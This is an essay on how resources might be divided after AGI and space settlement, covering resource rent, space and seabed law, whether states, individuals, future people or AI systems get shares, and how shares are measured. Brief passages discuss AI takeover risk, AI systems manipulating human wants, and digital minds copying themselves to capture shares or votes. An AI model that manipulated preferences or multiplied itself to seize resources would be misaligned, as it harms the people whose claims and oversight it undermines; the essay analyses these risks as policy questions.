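Pullen defines natural resources as what exists independently of people, excluding any value people add by exploring for, extracting, transporting or improving it. By this definition, the sand used to make a chip is a natural resource, but it accounts for a tiny part of the chip's price, most of which comes from design and manufacturing.

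Full automation could change that. If robots dig up the materials, design the chip and run the factory, the remaining costs are energy, raw materials, land and the use of other machines. Robots made those machines from more energy, materials and land. The further back one traces the costs, the more of the price comes from nature, apart from any monopoly profit. The claim that nature belongs to everyone could then cover much more of the economy than it does today. The owners of the first robots would reply that their investment started the process, and that objection needs a separate answer.

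Sunlight is a natural resource, but a solar panel isn't. Sunlight earns rent only where good places to collect it are scarce. Empty desert is plentiful, so the sunlight falling on it is worth very little today. If someone surrounded the Sun with enough collectors to shade others, access to sunlight could become the most valuable right there is.

Data is a weaker case. People wrote the books and took the photographs that companies use to train AI, so nature didn't provide them. Training a model on a book also leaves enough and as good for others. If the writers deserve payment, it is because they contributed something. Paine's broader argument would cover data, chips and models. He wrote that anything a person accumulates beyond what their own hands can produce comes from living in society, so they owe part of it back, though he didn't say how much.

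### First use, discovery and improvement

The most familiar objection is that whoever uses something first should own it. The mining company went to the asteroid, and the other people in the example stayed at home. But the company already earns a normal return on its effort, so the objection needs to explain why being first should earn it another 70. The people with the most rockets will also usually be first, so a rule of first use would extend existing inequality into space. The rule is practical in that it is often easy to see who arrived first, but a registry could make claims just as clear without giving the first user the rent.

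The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a more general doubt, in a remark Pullen quotes: "there can be no distributive justice where no one distributes". Hayek thought a market's outcome was neither just nor unjust, because nobody decided on it. His argument is hard to apply to a founding division. If a founding body gives a company title to an asteroid, it has distributed something, and people can reasonably ask it why.

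Discovery is a better reason to pay more than the normal return. The economist Israel Kirzner argued that an undiscovered resource doesn't exist in any useful sense, so its discoverer has in effect created it. A founding body can accept that explorers need an incentive without accepting the whole argument. Suppose the 30 covered only the cost of mining, and the company had surveyed ten asteroids, each at a cost equivalent to 2 a year, before it found one worth mining. It would need 50 to cover its costs, so the true rent would be 50. A government that collected 70 would end exploration. This is a reason to count failed searches as costs or to pay finders a fee, but not to give them everything forever.

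Rent can also be very hard to separate from improvement, as Growiec and colleagues note about land and the infrastructure on it. A site may be valuable because it is near a river, because the owner drained it, or because the neighbours built a city. The company's accountants would also have good reason to report costs of 90 instead of 30.

An auction can replace much of the accounting. If several companies could mine the asteroid at a cost of 30, each should be willing to pay up to 70 a year for the right, and competition would push the price close to that. Auctions should work better in space than in an old city, because a founding body can hold them before anyone has built anything. But they need competition. If only one company has rockets that can reach the asteroid, it can bid 1 and win. The body could set a minimum price, but it would then have to estimate the costs after all. It could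 aim to collect, say, 50 of an estimated 70, so that a moderate error would not shut the mine down.

Supporters of private property in space add that people take better care of what they own, and that nobody will pay for a mine without the right to profit from it. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) reviews these arguments from a left-wing position and rejects them. It also describes a compromise that Rebecca Lowe proposed in a 2022 paper for the free-market Adam Smith Institute. An international committee would rent plots on the Moon for limited periods to people who show that they can improve them. A long enough lease would give a company time to recover its investment without giving it the land permanently. It would also avoid much of the argument about first use, since others could rent the plot later.

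### What the law says about space

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article I requires them to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but the treaty provides no mechanism for sharing anything.

Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, argues that under the treaty everyone may use space and nobody owns it, not even humanity as a whole. Countries that use it therefore owe no compensation for using common property. On this reading, Steiner's global fund in the asteroid example could not rest on the existing treaty and would need a new agreement.

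Deplano distinguishes three views of the duty to benefit all countries. Some scholars think it only forbids activities that harm other states, in which case the mining company would owe nothing from its 70. Others think an activity must benefit every state in some way, however unequally. On this view, publishing what the company learns about asteroids might be enough, and individual statements during the negotiations suggest that delegates had scientific data in mind. A third group thinks poorer states must receive real benefits, suited to what they are able to use. Deplano would replace these general formulas with a test of proportionality, applied case by case, to determine how much each operator should share.

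The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes much further and declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Deplano takes it to cover other bodies in the solar system too. Its members must set up an international system to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. One aim of that system is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. But the members would share only among themselves, and only 17 states have ratified the agreement, none of them a major space power.

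States and experts still disagree sharply about whether a company may own what it mines in space, according to *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban on appropriation exists to prevent conflicts over territory and doesn't extend to mining. The United States passed a law recognising commercial rights to space resources in 2015, followed by Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Étienne Schneider, a former economy minister of Luxembourg, thinks his country's law attracted investment and that Europe should have one too, as Kriening (2026) reports in *Why Europe Needs a Space Resources Law of Its Own*.

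The American-led Artemis Accords take the same side, holding that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They had 70 signatories by August 2026, but they are not binding and don't amend the 1967 treaty, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed space "the province of all humans" and open to development and use by American citizens, but his proclamation contains no plan for sharing the proceeds with non-Americans. Cowing (2026), in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, prints the full text and doubts that it adds anything to decades-old treaties.

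A United Nations working group published a consolidated draft of non-binding principles on space resources in September, ahead of six meetings planned before April 2027 (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). COPUOS is the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space. The group hopes to reach consensus in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026).

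Earlier drafts show how far apart the members were. Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), from July, included one member's proposal to explore ways of sharing benefits equitably, which the group had not yet discussed in detail. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that in October the members still had no common understanding on whether extraction counts as appropriation. The July draft also defined "space resources" to exclude solar energy and satellite orbits, though members had not agreed on this definition. Under it, the principles would cover ice and metals but leave out the largest item in the inventory.

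The researcher Petr Zimčík has designed a global tax on space mining that would pay countries without space technology, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Rymdgruvorna har inte startat*. This resembles George's tax, except that the money goes to governments. The philosopher James Schwartz has suggested giving states tradable mining rights. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, worries that this would strengthen national claims to resources that should belong to all humanity, and prefers to copy the rules for the deep seabed.

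### The seabed as a test

The seabed beyond national waters comes closer to common ownership than space does. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, all rights to the seabed's minerals belong to humankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority manages them on humankind's behalf, which includes collecting and sharing the proceeds. The Outer Space Treaty names no owner and creates no such body.

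The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, but its members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. The Authority delayed the rules again at a council meeting in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. More than 40 governments oppose mining for now because they want to know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

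The United States never joined the convention, and it has begun to license mining in international waters under its own law. Conservation groups sued in September over the government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If the government grants the permit, the company could start to mine what the convention calls the common heritage of mankind while the Authority is still working on its rules. A founding body that declared space common property would face the same problem with any power that could reach space and refused to sign.

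## Deciding who receives a share

Declaring space common property leaves open who the owners are. They could be the 193 member states of the United Nations, the eight billion people alive today, or a larger group that includes AI systems and people who don't exist yet.

### One country, three shares

The choice greatly changes each country's share. The United States has 4.2 percent of the world's population and produces 26 percent of its output, according to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). Nigeria has about 2.9 percent of the population (United Nations 2024 estimates) and produces roughly 0.2 percent of output (International Monetary Fund estimates). The last two columns of the table show what an average citizen would get, as a multiple of the world average, if each government distributed its whole share to its citizens.

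| Rule | United States | Nigeria | Average American | Average Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| By population | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1 | 1 |
| By output | 26% | 0.2% | 6.2 | 0.07 |

If resources were divided by economic output, an American would get about 90 times as much as a Nigerian. Giving each state one equal share would disadvantage all populous countries. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would get as much as India, and each Tuvaluan would get more than 4,000 times the world average.

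Counting states also gives governments a reason to change the number of states. If the United States broke up into fifty countries, they would hold 50 of 242 shares, or about 21 percent of the total instead of 0.5 percent. If shares are based on economic output, they depend heavily on when output is measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on *AI 2040*, describes a scenario in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. Population is harder to manipulate, at least while adding a person requires a nine-month pregnancy.

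### The case for states

States already have the legal standing to make a deal. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a government is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. 193 delegations can also negotiate much more easily than eight billion people can, and governments have courts, tax offices and armies to enforce what they agree.

But the argument from enforcement favours strong states more than states in general. If claimants qualify by having the power to enforce a deal, the United States and China may be the only two. In *AI 2040*, they make the agreement and later bring in the other countries as observers with almost no voting power, who accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth it produces. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could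 do much with AI anyway.

Self-determination is a better reason, since it applies to weak states too. People who share laws and institutions often want to decide together how to use what they have. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and that they must exercise it for the well-being of the country's people. That wording arguably gives citizens a claim against their own government. But the declaration concerns resources within a country's territory, and national borders, often drawn by conquerors and colonial officials, are a poor guide to who should have an asteroid. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that existing territorial arrangements can't provide a stable framework, because the vast majority of future resources lie in space.

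In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls sided with states, or more precisely "peoples". He imagined representatives of whole societies choosing the rules of international life. They would agree to help poor societies only until those societies could run decent institutions of their own. He rejected permanent redistribution partly because he thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and the industriousness of its people, and much less on its resources. Japan, for example, is rich despite having few resources.

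That reason would be much weaker after AGI, when industriousness earns little and income comes from owning things. Rawls also argued that if one society saves and industrialises while another prefers a more leisurely life, it is unfair to tax the first for the second's benefit. This may still be a good objection to repeated redistribution, but it doesn't justify an unequal first division, because no society has yet made any choices with its share.

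### The case for individuals

Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field, and that delegates to a global negotiation would insist on sharing resources if they didn't know which ones their own country had. He concluded that each person has an equal initial claim to the world's natural resources, and that departures from equality need to benefit those who have least. For a founding body, this supports something close to the population rule.

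Thomas Pogge's proposed Global Resources Dividend is more modest. Governments would keep control of their territory, but the world's poor would have a stake in it, like shareholders without a vote. A country that used or sold a natural resource would pay a small part of its value into a fund against poverty. Pogge suggested raising about 1 percent of world output this way. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1 percent would be ten times everything the world produces today.

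Mathias Risse argues in *On Global Justice* (2012) that humanity owns the Earth in common, but that this guarantees each person only an equal opportunity to satisfy basic needs. A founding body that followed him could leave countries with very unequal amounts of resources.

Under any of these views, the body could set each country's share by population and let governments administer it, rather than create eight billion separate shares, as long as every country is included. Bostrom calculates that if the US government took over AI development and shared the ownership equally among Americans only, the Gini coefficient for worldwide ownership of AI would be about 0.96. That is higher than the 0.90 to 0.92 he estimates for worldwide ownership of company stock, which is already extremely unequal.

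### Governments that don't answer to their people

If governments receive the shares, dictators will receive some of them. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. Dividing the shares among governments by population would give autocracies nearly three quarters of the total.

One critic of *AI 2040* warned in 2026 that if an agreement lets each government do as it likes in its own part of space, a dictator could end up with arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people. Nobody outside could help them without breaking the agreement. The critic concedes that it is hard to avoid this without making a worse outcome more likely. A great power is also unlikely to sign a deal from which it expects nothing.

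*AI 2040* has rules against slavery and torture. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops one of the scenario's ideas for enforcing such rules. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that would remain stronger than anything the settlers could build. It would audit their computers and stop them from seizing other people's resources, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale. A distant court couldn't enforce the rules, because news of a crime in another galaxy might take millions of years to reach it.

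Forethought acknowledges that a bad set of rules could become permanent, that one bug could affect every settlement, and that the surveillance would probably be extensive. It would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow rules. But narrow rules would permit many dictatorships. A ruler who never held an election would break none of them, as long as he tortured nobody and stayed out of other people's galaxies. The founders could add political rights to the list, but autocratic governments would have the most reason to refuse.

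In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one commenter suggests a right to leave. To use it, people would need somewhere to go and something to live on, which they would lack if their government held their whole share. They would also have to want to leave, and another commenter expects some believers to tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, and others to do the same to prove their loyalty. One reply is that dogmas rarely stay the same for more than a few hundred years, but this pattern comes from a world without such assistants.

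Citizens could instead own the shares and let states manage them. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which governments, sovereign wealth funds and charities could buy stock for people too poor to buy it. Those people could then decide democratically how to vote the stock. For space, each citizen's share could be held in an account that moves with them if they emigrate. If a tenth of the population left, the government would lose a tenth of the resources, so even a dictator would have some reason to treat people well. But the dictator would also have a reason to close the border, so the accounts would need a manager that the government couldn't intimidate.

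Giving shares directly to individuals doesn't remove the problem entirely. Someone who owns a thousand galaxies and fills them with new people is effectively their government. Commenters on *AI 2040* worry about owners who would create life in order to be worshipped, and about religious and secular fanatics. Others answer that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than religious war, and that the likely alternative is a fight over whose values fill the universe.

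### People who don't exist yet

Those new people would be born into a universe that somebody else already owned. Hubinger objected for this reason that equal division among the living makes them oligarchs over everyone born later. If the American colonists had divided all of the continent's future wealth among themselves in 1700, everyone since would have had to live on what an ancestor or a stranger chose to pass on.

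Inheritance would also undo the equality. Suppose everyone in one family line leaves their whole share to a single heir, while everyone in another divides theirs equally among four. After five generations, the first line has one heir with a whole share, while the second has 1,024 heirs with about a thousandth of a share each.

One reply is that the people alive now control the resources and may divide them as they like, and that those who care about later generations can provide for them out of their own shares. But if control gives people the right to divide resources, the few companies and governments that control most AI could use the same argument against everyone else alive. The argument also doesn't cover galaxies that no probe has reached, because nobody controls them.

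People who didn't know whether they would be born early or late wouldn't let the early people take everything, so Rawls keeps the people behind his veil of ignorance from knowing which generation they belong to. Someone who favors the living can answer that we do know our generation, and that later people may be so different from us, perhaps because someone has modified them, that we could never have been in their place. That may be a reason to distrust the thought experiment, but it is hard to see why later people should receive nothing because they are different.

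Some philosophers hold that we have duties only to people who already exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", and points out that a strict version of this view would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version is compatible with reserving resources, because a reserve provides for any new people who come to exist without obliging anyone to create them.

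The reserve could be very large without making people alive today poor. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. For eight billion people, that adds up to 0.0008 percent of the total. If the accessible universe has 10^21 stars, each person would get the equivalent of a million stars. A more generous suggestion is that present humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 percent.

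They also think the dead should perhaps count, since we can carry out their wishes, and that past generations might get at least 1 percent of humanity's allocation. Giving the dead equal shares would cut each living person's share to about 7 percent of what it would be if only the living counted, since the Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born.

The founders could also leave most of space to be divided later. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes dividing everything within 1,000 light-years now and letting a future competition or civic process assign each further shell of the same thickness. If stars were spread evenly, the first of these shells would have seven times as many stars as the initial sphere, and the second would have nineteen times as many as that sphere.

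Alternatively, every newborn could get a share equal to everyone else's, with existing shares shrinking to match. This is manageable because humans reproduce slowly. At today's rate of about 132 million births a year, each existing share would shrink by roughly 1.6 percent annually, or by less if shares return to the pool when their holders die.

### AI systems as claimants

Whether any AI system has interests of its own is an open question. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma whose mind works much like an adult human's. She must live under society's rules but can't vote, own property or sign a contract. If people have a claim to a share because of what their minds are like, it is hard to explain why Emma has none. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that any arrangement could be tested against the principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious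 experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

The case for AI property rights can also be made without relying on consciousness. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game-theoretic models to argue that, under current law, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals may each do best by permanently disabling the other, even though the conflict would harm both. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, they would have more to gain from peace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for similar rights because they could prevent great harms, but warns that some could make a takeover easier.

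A right to own property is different from a share in the founding division. Companies, for example, can own land but aren't given any when they register. A founding body could let AI systems keep what they earn without giving them anything at the start, but the systems would then depend on whoever owned the hardware they run on. Another option, which Bostrom and Shulman suggest, is to preserve copies of early AI systems and compensate them later, when it is safer.

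Voters may not support much more than that. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences. Their median forecast was that 60 percent of citizens would believe such minds exist ten years after the first one. The median forecast was that only 30 percent would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm.

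### When claimants can copy themselves

Suppose the founders include digital minds on equal terms, and there are 8 trillion units of resources to divide among 8 billion claimants. Each would get 1,000 units. If one digital mind makes 8 billion copies of itself before the division, using 1 unit per copy, there would be 16 billion claimants and each would get 500. The copies would together receive 4 trillion units, while making them took 8 billion.

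Others would have to copy themselves too or fall behind. Another copy is worth making as long as a share exceeds the 1 unit needed to make it, so copying would stop only at about 8 trillion claimants with 1 unit each. A human who had expected 1,000 units would get 1, and making copies would have used up nearly all the resources.

Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. Equal payments would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. If copies could vote, they would also be a huge majority and could rewrite the property rules. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are relatively separate and easy to count.

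*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the problem of a large number of minds with the problem of individual minds that gain unusually much from resources. Copying alone is enough to create the first problem, because even if no digital mind had a stronger claim than a human, enough of them could still take nearly everything.

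The simplest remedy is to count only those who exist on a fixed date. If the founders announce the date in advance, anyone with spare hardware will make copies until then. A date in the past would exclude those copies, but also recent babies. Either way, the living become oligarchs again because everyone born later gets nothing.

A second remedy is one share per lineage, meaning an original and all its copies. When a reader of *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* warned that people would clone themselves before each new round, the author suggested treating all the clones as one entity. But two copies that separated a century ago may have little in common, and they would have to agree on how to use a single share. The founders would also have to decide when a modified copy becomes someone new. A new mind can fall anywhere between an exact duplicate and a child who starts out with a few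 of its parent's traits, and people will create minds just past wherever the founders draw the line. For example, an AI company could train a thousand slightly different models instead of running one model a thousand times.

Splitting the creator's share among the creator and the copies removes the profit from copying and lets each of them live independently. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this for votes. Someone with 1,000 units who made 999 copies would end up with 1 unit, as would each copy. But the copies didn't choose this, and they would be a thousand times poorer than other people. If human children got new shares, the rule would also treat copies worse than children. If children had to split their parents' shares, those from large families would start with less. A company with no share of its own could also create minds and have nothing to split with them.

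Shulman and Bostrom also consider limits on reproduction. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Governments would probably respond by issuing a limited number of permits, or by requiring parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs. Requiring bonds for digital minds would make it easier for the rich to create them, and requiring permits would give a lot of power to whoever issues the permits.

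Either system would require inspections of private computers, since anyone with hidden hardware could otherwise create new claimants. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and suggest that the inspector could be an AI that forgets everything except whether it found a crime. They also think governments might limit the political power of illegal copies. That would weaken the incentive to make them but penalise the copies for what their creator did.

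The founders could instead give humans and digital minds each a fixed portion of the total, so that copying digital minds would reduce only the digital minds' individual shares. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which humans get 0.01 percent and digital minds get the rest. Even 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The rule would have to specify which group a person belongs to after moving their mind to a computer. Humans would also be a tiny minority that relied on digital minds to respect the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it, but question whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences so that they will consent.

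## Deciding what a share consists of

Two claimants can receive the same number of robots and still have very unequal lives if one is healthy and the other is in constant pain. The founders need a way to compare shares before they can say whether those shares are equal or whether anyone has enough.

In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third needs a lot of money to go into politics, and a fourth is a poet who needs very little. If the father wants to give them equal resources, he will probably divide his money equally. If he wants their lives to go equally well, he will leave more to the blind child, but then he also has to decide whether to leave more to the playboy.

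Philosophers mostly measure people's shares by their resources (what they have), their welfare (how happy or satisfied they are), or their capabilities (what they are able to do and be).

### Welfare and expensive tastes

Money matters because of what it does for people's lives, so it seems odd to care whether they have equal amounts of it. This is the main attraction of measuring shares by welfare. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) says welfare can mean either enjoyment or having the world match one's preferences, whether or not one ever finds out. Either version explains why the blind child should get more.

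Both also favour people whose tastes take more resources to satisfy. Suppose two people divide 100 units, and one loves champagne and needs four times as many units to be as satisfied as the other, who drinks beer. Equal welfare requires giving 80 units to the champagne drinker and 20 to the beer drinker. The beer drinker then gets 30 fewer units than under an even split because of someone else's tastes. Most people would find this unfair. Rawls's explanation is that people have some part in forming their own tastes, so they can reasonably be expected to accept the consequences.

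People's standards for a good life cause a similar problem. Dworkin describes Jack and Jill, who have the same income and health and enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any busy life is valuable, while Jill has read Nietzsche and considers an ordinary life a failure. If the aim were to make them rate their lives equally, Jack would have to give Jill money, even though their ratings differ only because they disagree about what makes a life valuable.

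Welfare can also mislead in the opposite direction. People who grew up with very little often learn to want little, so a rule that equalised satisfaction would leave them poor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) points out. Other people enjoy humiliating those they look down on, and they shouldn't get extra resources to compensate for being stopped.

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who would equalise people's opportunities for welfare. A shopper who goes to an expensive grocer because he can't be bothered to walk to the market would get nothing extra, but someone with kidney failure would get dialysis. Cohen accepts this distinction between choice and bad luck, and points out that Rawls has trouble with it. Rawls refuses to reward effort because nobody can tell how much of it comes from good fortune, so it is hard to see why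 he holds people fully responsible for their tastes.

Dworkin later answered that Arneson's kind of view collapses into plain equality of welfare, according to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015). He argued that people cultivate tastes because of deeper, unchosen convictions about what is worth having, so a view that denies compensation only for chosen tastes would deny it for almost none.

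### Resources and unequal ability to use them

A founding body that measures resources doesn't need to ask how anyone feels. Rawls's list of primary goods includes rights, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect as well as income and wealth. Dworkin would divide resources through an imaginary auction, which is mainly relevant if the shares are meant to be equal. Under either approach, people who want expensive things such as champagne have to pay for them out of their own shares.

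The economist Amartya Sen raised the standard objection in *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). He called it a kind of fetishism to value goods without asking what they do for people. Rawls's rule for distributing income gives someone no more and no less for being unable to walk, although the same income does less for them. Rawls had argued that hard cases can distract us by arousing pity. Sen answered that leaving them out for fear of a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also denied that the problem affects only a few people, since needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size.

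Dworkin bases compensation for a disability on how much insurance people would have bought against it if they had all faced the same risk and had the same money to spend. Suppose one person in 100 will go blind, and the average person would pay 200 for cover. The premiums from every 100 people would add up to 20,000, so the government collects that much from them in tax and gives it to the person who goes blind.

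Course notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) raise two objections. Nobody actually bought the policy, so it is unclear why it should bind anyone. The average policy might also pay too little. If the blind person needs 30,000 for decent housing and care, a payment of 20,000 hardly treats their life as equally important.

Cohen thinks that neither resources nor welfare is enough on its own to measure a person's share. He imagines a man whose legs are paralysed but who is unusually cheerful. Most egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without asking whether he is unhappy, so they must care about more than welfare. The man can also move his arms better than most people, but moving them causes severe pain afterwards. Egalitarians would pay for medicine to treat the pain even though his arms work well, so they must also care about more than resources. Cohen therefore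 proposes equal access to "advantage", which includes both resources and welfare. He admits that the idea needs much more work.

### Capabilities and the choice of a list

Sen proposed looking instead at what people can do. His examples of basic capabilities include moving about, getting enough food, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. Under this approach, the cheerful man gets his wheelchair because he can't move about, regardless of his mood or wealth.

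Somebody has to decide which capabilities count and how much weight each gets. Suppose Ana scores 9 for mobility and 3 for taking part in social life, while Ben scores 5 and 6. If both capabilities count equally, Ana averages 6 and Ben 5.5, so Ben is worse off. If social life counts twice as much as mobility, Ana averages 5 and Ben about 5.7, so Ana is worse off. Sen conceded that the weights would depend on the culture, though he noted that Rawls's list of goods needs weights too.

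According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen deliberately left much of the theory open, which led the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to develop a more definite version that lists capabilities she thinks every society must secure. Critics call this paternalistic because it overrides people's own views about what makes their lives good. One reply is that a capability is only an option, so someone able to take part in politics may still choose not to. Sen replies that the public should settle the list through democratic debate. That is reasonable for an established democracy, but a founding body may have to choose a list before it has agreed on who votes.

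A more modest approach avoids most of the weighting. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Keyun Ruan, 2026) proposes minimum levels that no gain elsewhere can offset, so better entertainment could never make up for the loss of basic health. The founders would still have to choose the minimums, but they wouldn't need to work out how much entertainment is worth a given amount of health care.

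### How enhancement could change the comparison

Sen said that the difference between goods and capabilities wouldn't matter a great deal if people were very like each other. Cheap cures for blindness and paralysis would make people more alike, and greater wealth would make the remaining differences matter less. A treatment that costs $50,000 a year takes most of an income of $60,000 but only half a percent of an income of $10 million. Both changes weaken the main objection to measuring shares by resources rather than capabilities.

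Medicine and cognitive enhancement don't remove the differences in what people can do with the same resources. Some obstacles come from other people, such as employers who won't hire women, and medicine can't fix those. Some Deaf people regard deafness as part of their culture and would refuse a cure. Cognitive enhancement might widen the differences if the rich get it first and use it to find better investments.

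Shulman and Bostrom expect reworking an existing brain to be harder than designing a new mind, and they warn that radical changes could destroy a person's identity. So even if biological humans become more alike, the gap between them and digital minds could be enormous.

### Minds that get far more from each unit

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "utility monster" for a being that gains far more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. It was a thought experiment meant to embarrass utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could build such minds, and they prefer the more polite term "super-beneficiary". They describe nine ways to get there, including these:

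- **Low running costs.** If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, each unit of energy would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human. The cost of hardware would rise roughly in line with speed until the mind got close to the limits of the technology, so it could keep buying more experience at about the same price.
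- **Lasting pleasure.** Boredom and tolerance make human pleasures fade, probably because evolution selected for reproduction and not for happiness. Designers could leave these mechanisms out.
- **Easy preferences.** A mind that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars already has everything it wants.

Some philosophers would refuse to count a preference like the one in the last example. But Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could avoid this objection by creating minds that want knowledge, friendship and achievement, and supplying these with few resources in virtual reality.

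The choice of measure can greatly change how resources are divided. Suppose a human and a digital mind divide 1,001 units of resources, and each unit gives the human 1 unit of welfare and the digital mind 1,000.

| Aim | Human's resources | Digital mind's resources | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal welfare | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Equal resources | 500.5 | 500.5 | About 501,000 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 1,001 | 1,001,000 |

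Equal welfare looks good for the human only because this digital mind is so easy to satisfy. Someone who wanted more resources could instead build a mind that needs 1,000 units for each unit of welfare, and equalising welfare would then give that mind 1,000 of the 1,001 units. Maximising welfare therefore rewards people for designing minds that are easy to satisfy, while equalising it rewards them for designing ones that are almost impossible to satisfy. Dividing resources equally rewards neither, though people could still gain by making copies.

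Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01 percent of resources, avoids choosing between these rules. They estimate that a utilitarian would consider it 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything, and that humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything. The 90 percent figure would be far too high for someone who could keep turning extra resources into extra years of life.

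### When people can edit their tastes

Cohen notes that people can become more satisfied by cultivating preferences that are easier to satisfy. Today this takes years and often fails. If a safe treatment could make someone love beer as much as champagne, keeping the expensive taste would become a choice, and Arneson's principle would no longer compensate for it. That seems fine for champagne, but much less attractive when the expensive preference is to make a pilgrimage required by one's religion or to keep a dying language alive.

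Editing would also make welfare a dangerous measure for governments to use. A government required to make everyone equally satisfied could give some people tiny shares and alter those people so they didn't mind. They would still be poor when judged by resources or capabilities.

Something similar can happen without brain surgery. Ruan argues that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, so people's choices may be poor evidence of what is good for them. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Elija Perrier (2026) argues that a classic theorem in economics holds after AGI only if somebody has already dealt with manipulation and decided which AI systems count. According to the theorem, under ideal conditions, no rearrangement of a market's outcome could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. An outcome that is efficient when only humans count may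 be wasteful once some AI systems count too.

For most of the division, these problems favour measuring shares in resources, mainly because nobody can then enlarge a claim by changing what a mind wants. A short list of capabilities could still set a minimum for humans. If that minimum extended to every new kind of mind, someone could again enlarge a claim by designing a mind that needs a whole star to move about.

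### From income to control

Even if everyone agrees to measure resources, a share could be a monthly payment or a robot in the garage. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income:

- **Philanthropy:** The owners of the robots give money away because they want to, or because they expect it of one another. Recipients control nothing.
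- **Universal basic income:** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the owners only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country.
- **Sovereign wealth fund:** The government owns shares and pays out the dividends, as Alaska's fund does, or spends them on public services, as Norway's does. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still gets its dividends if a company moves abroad.
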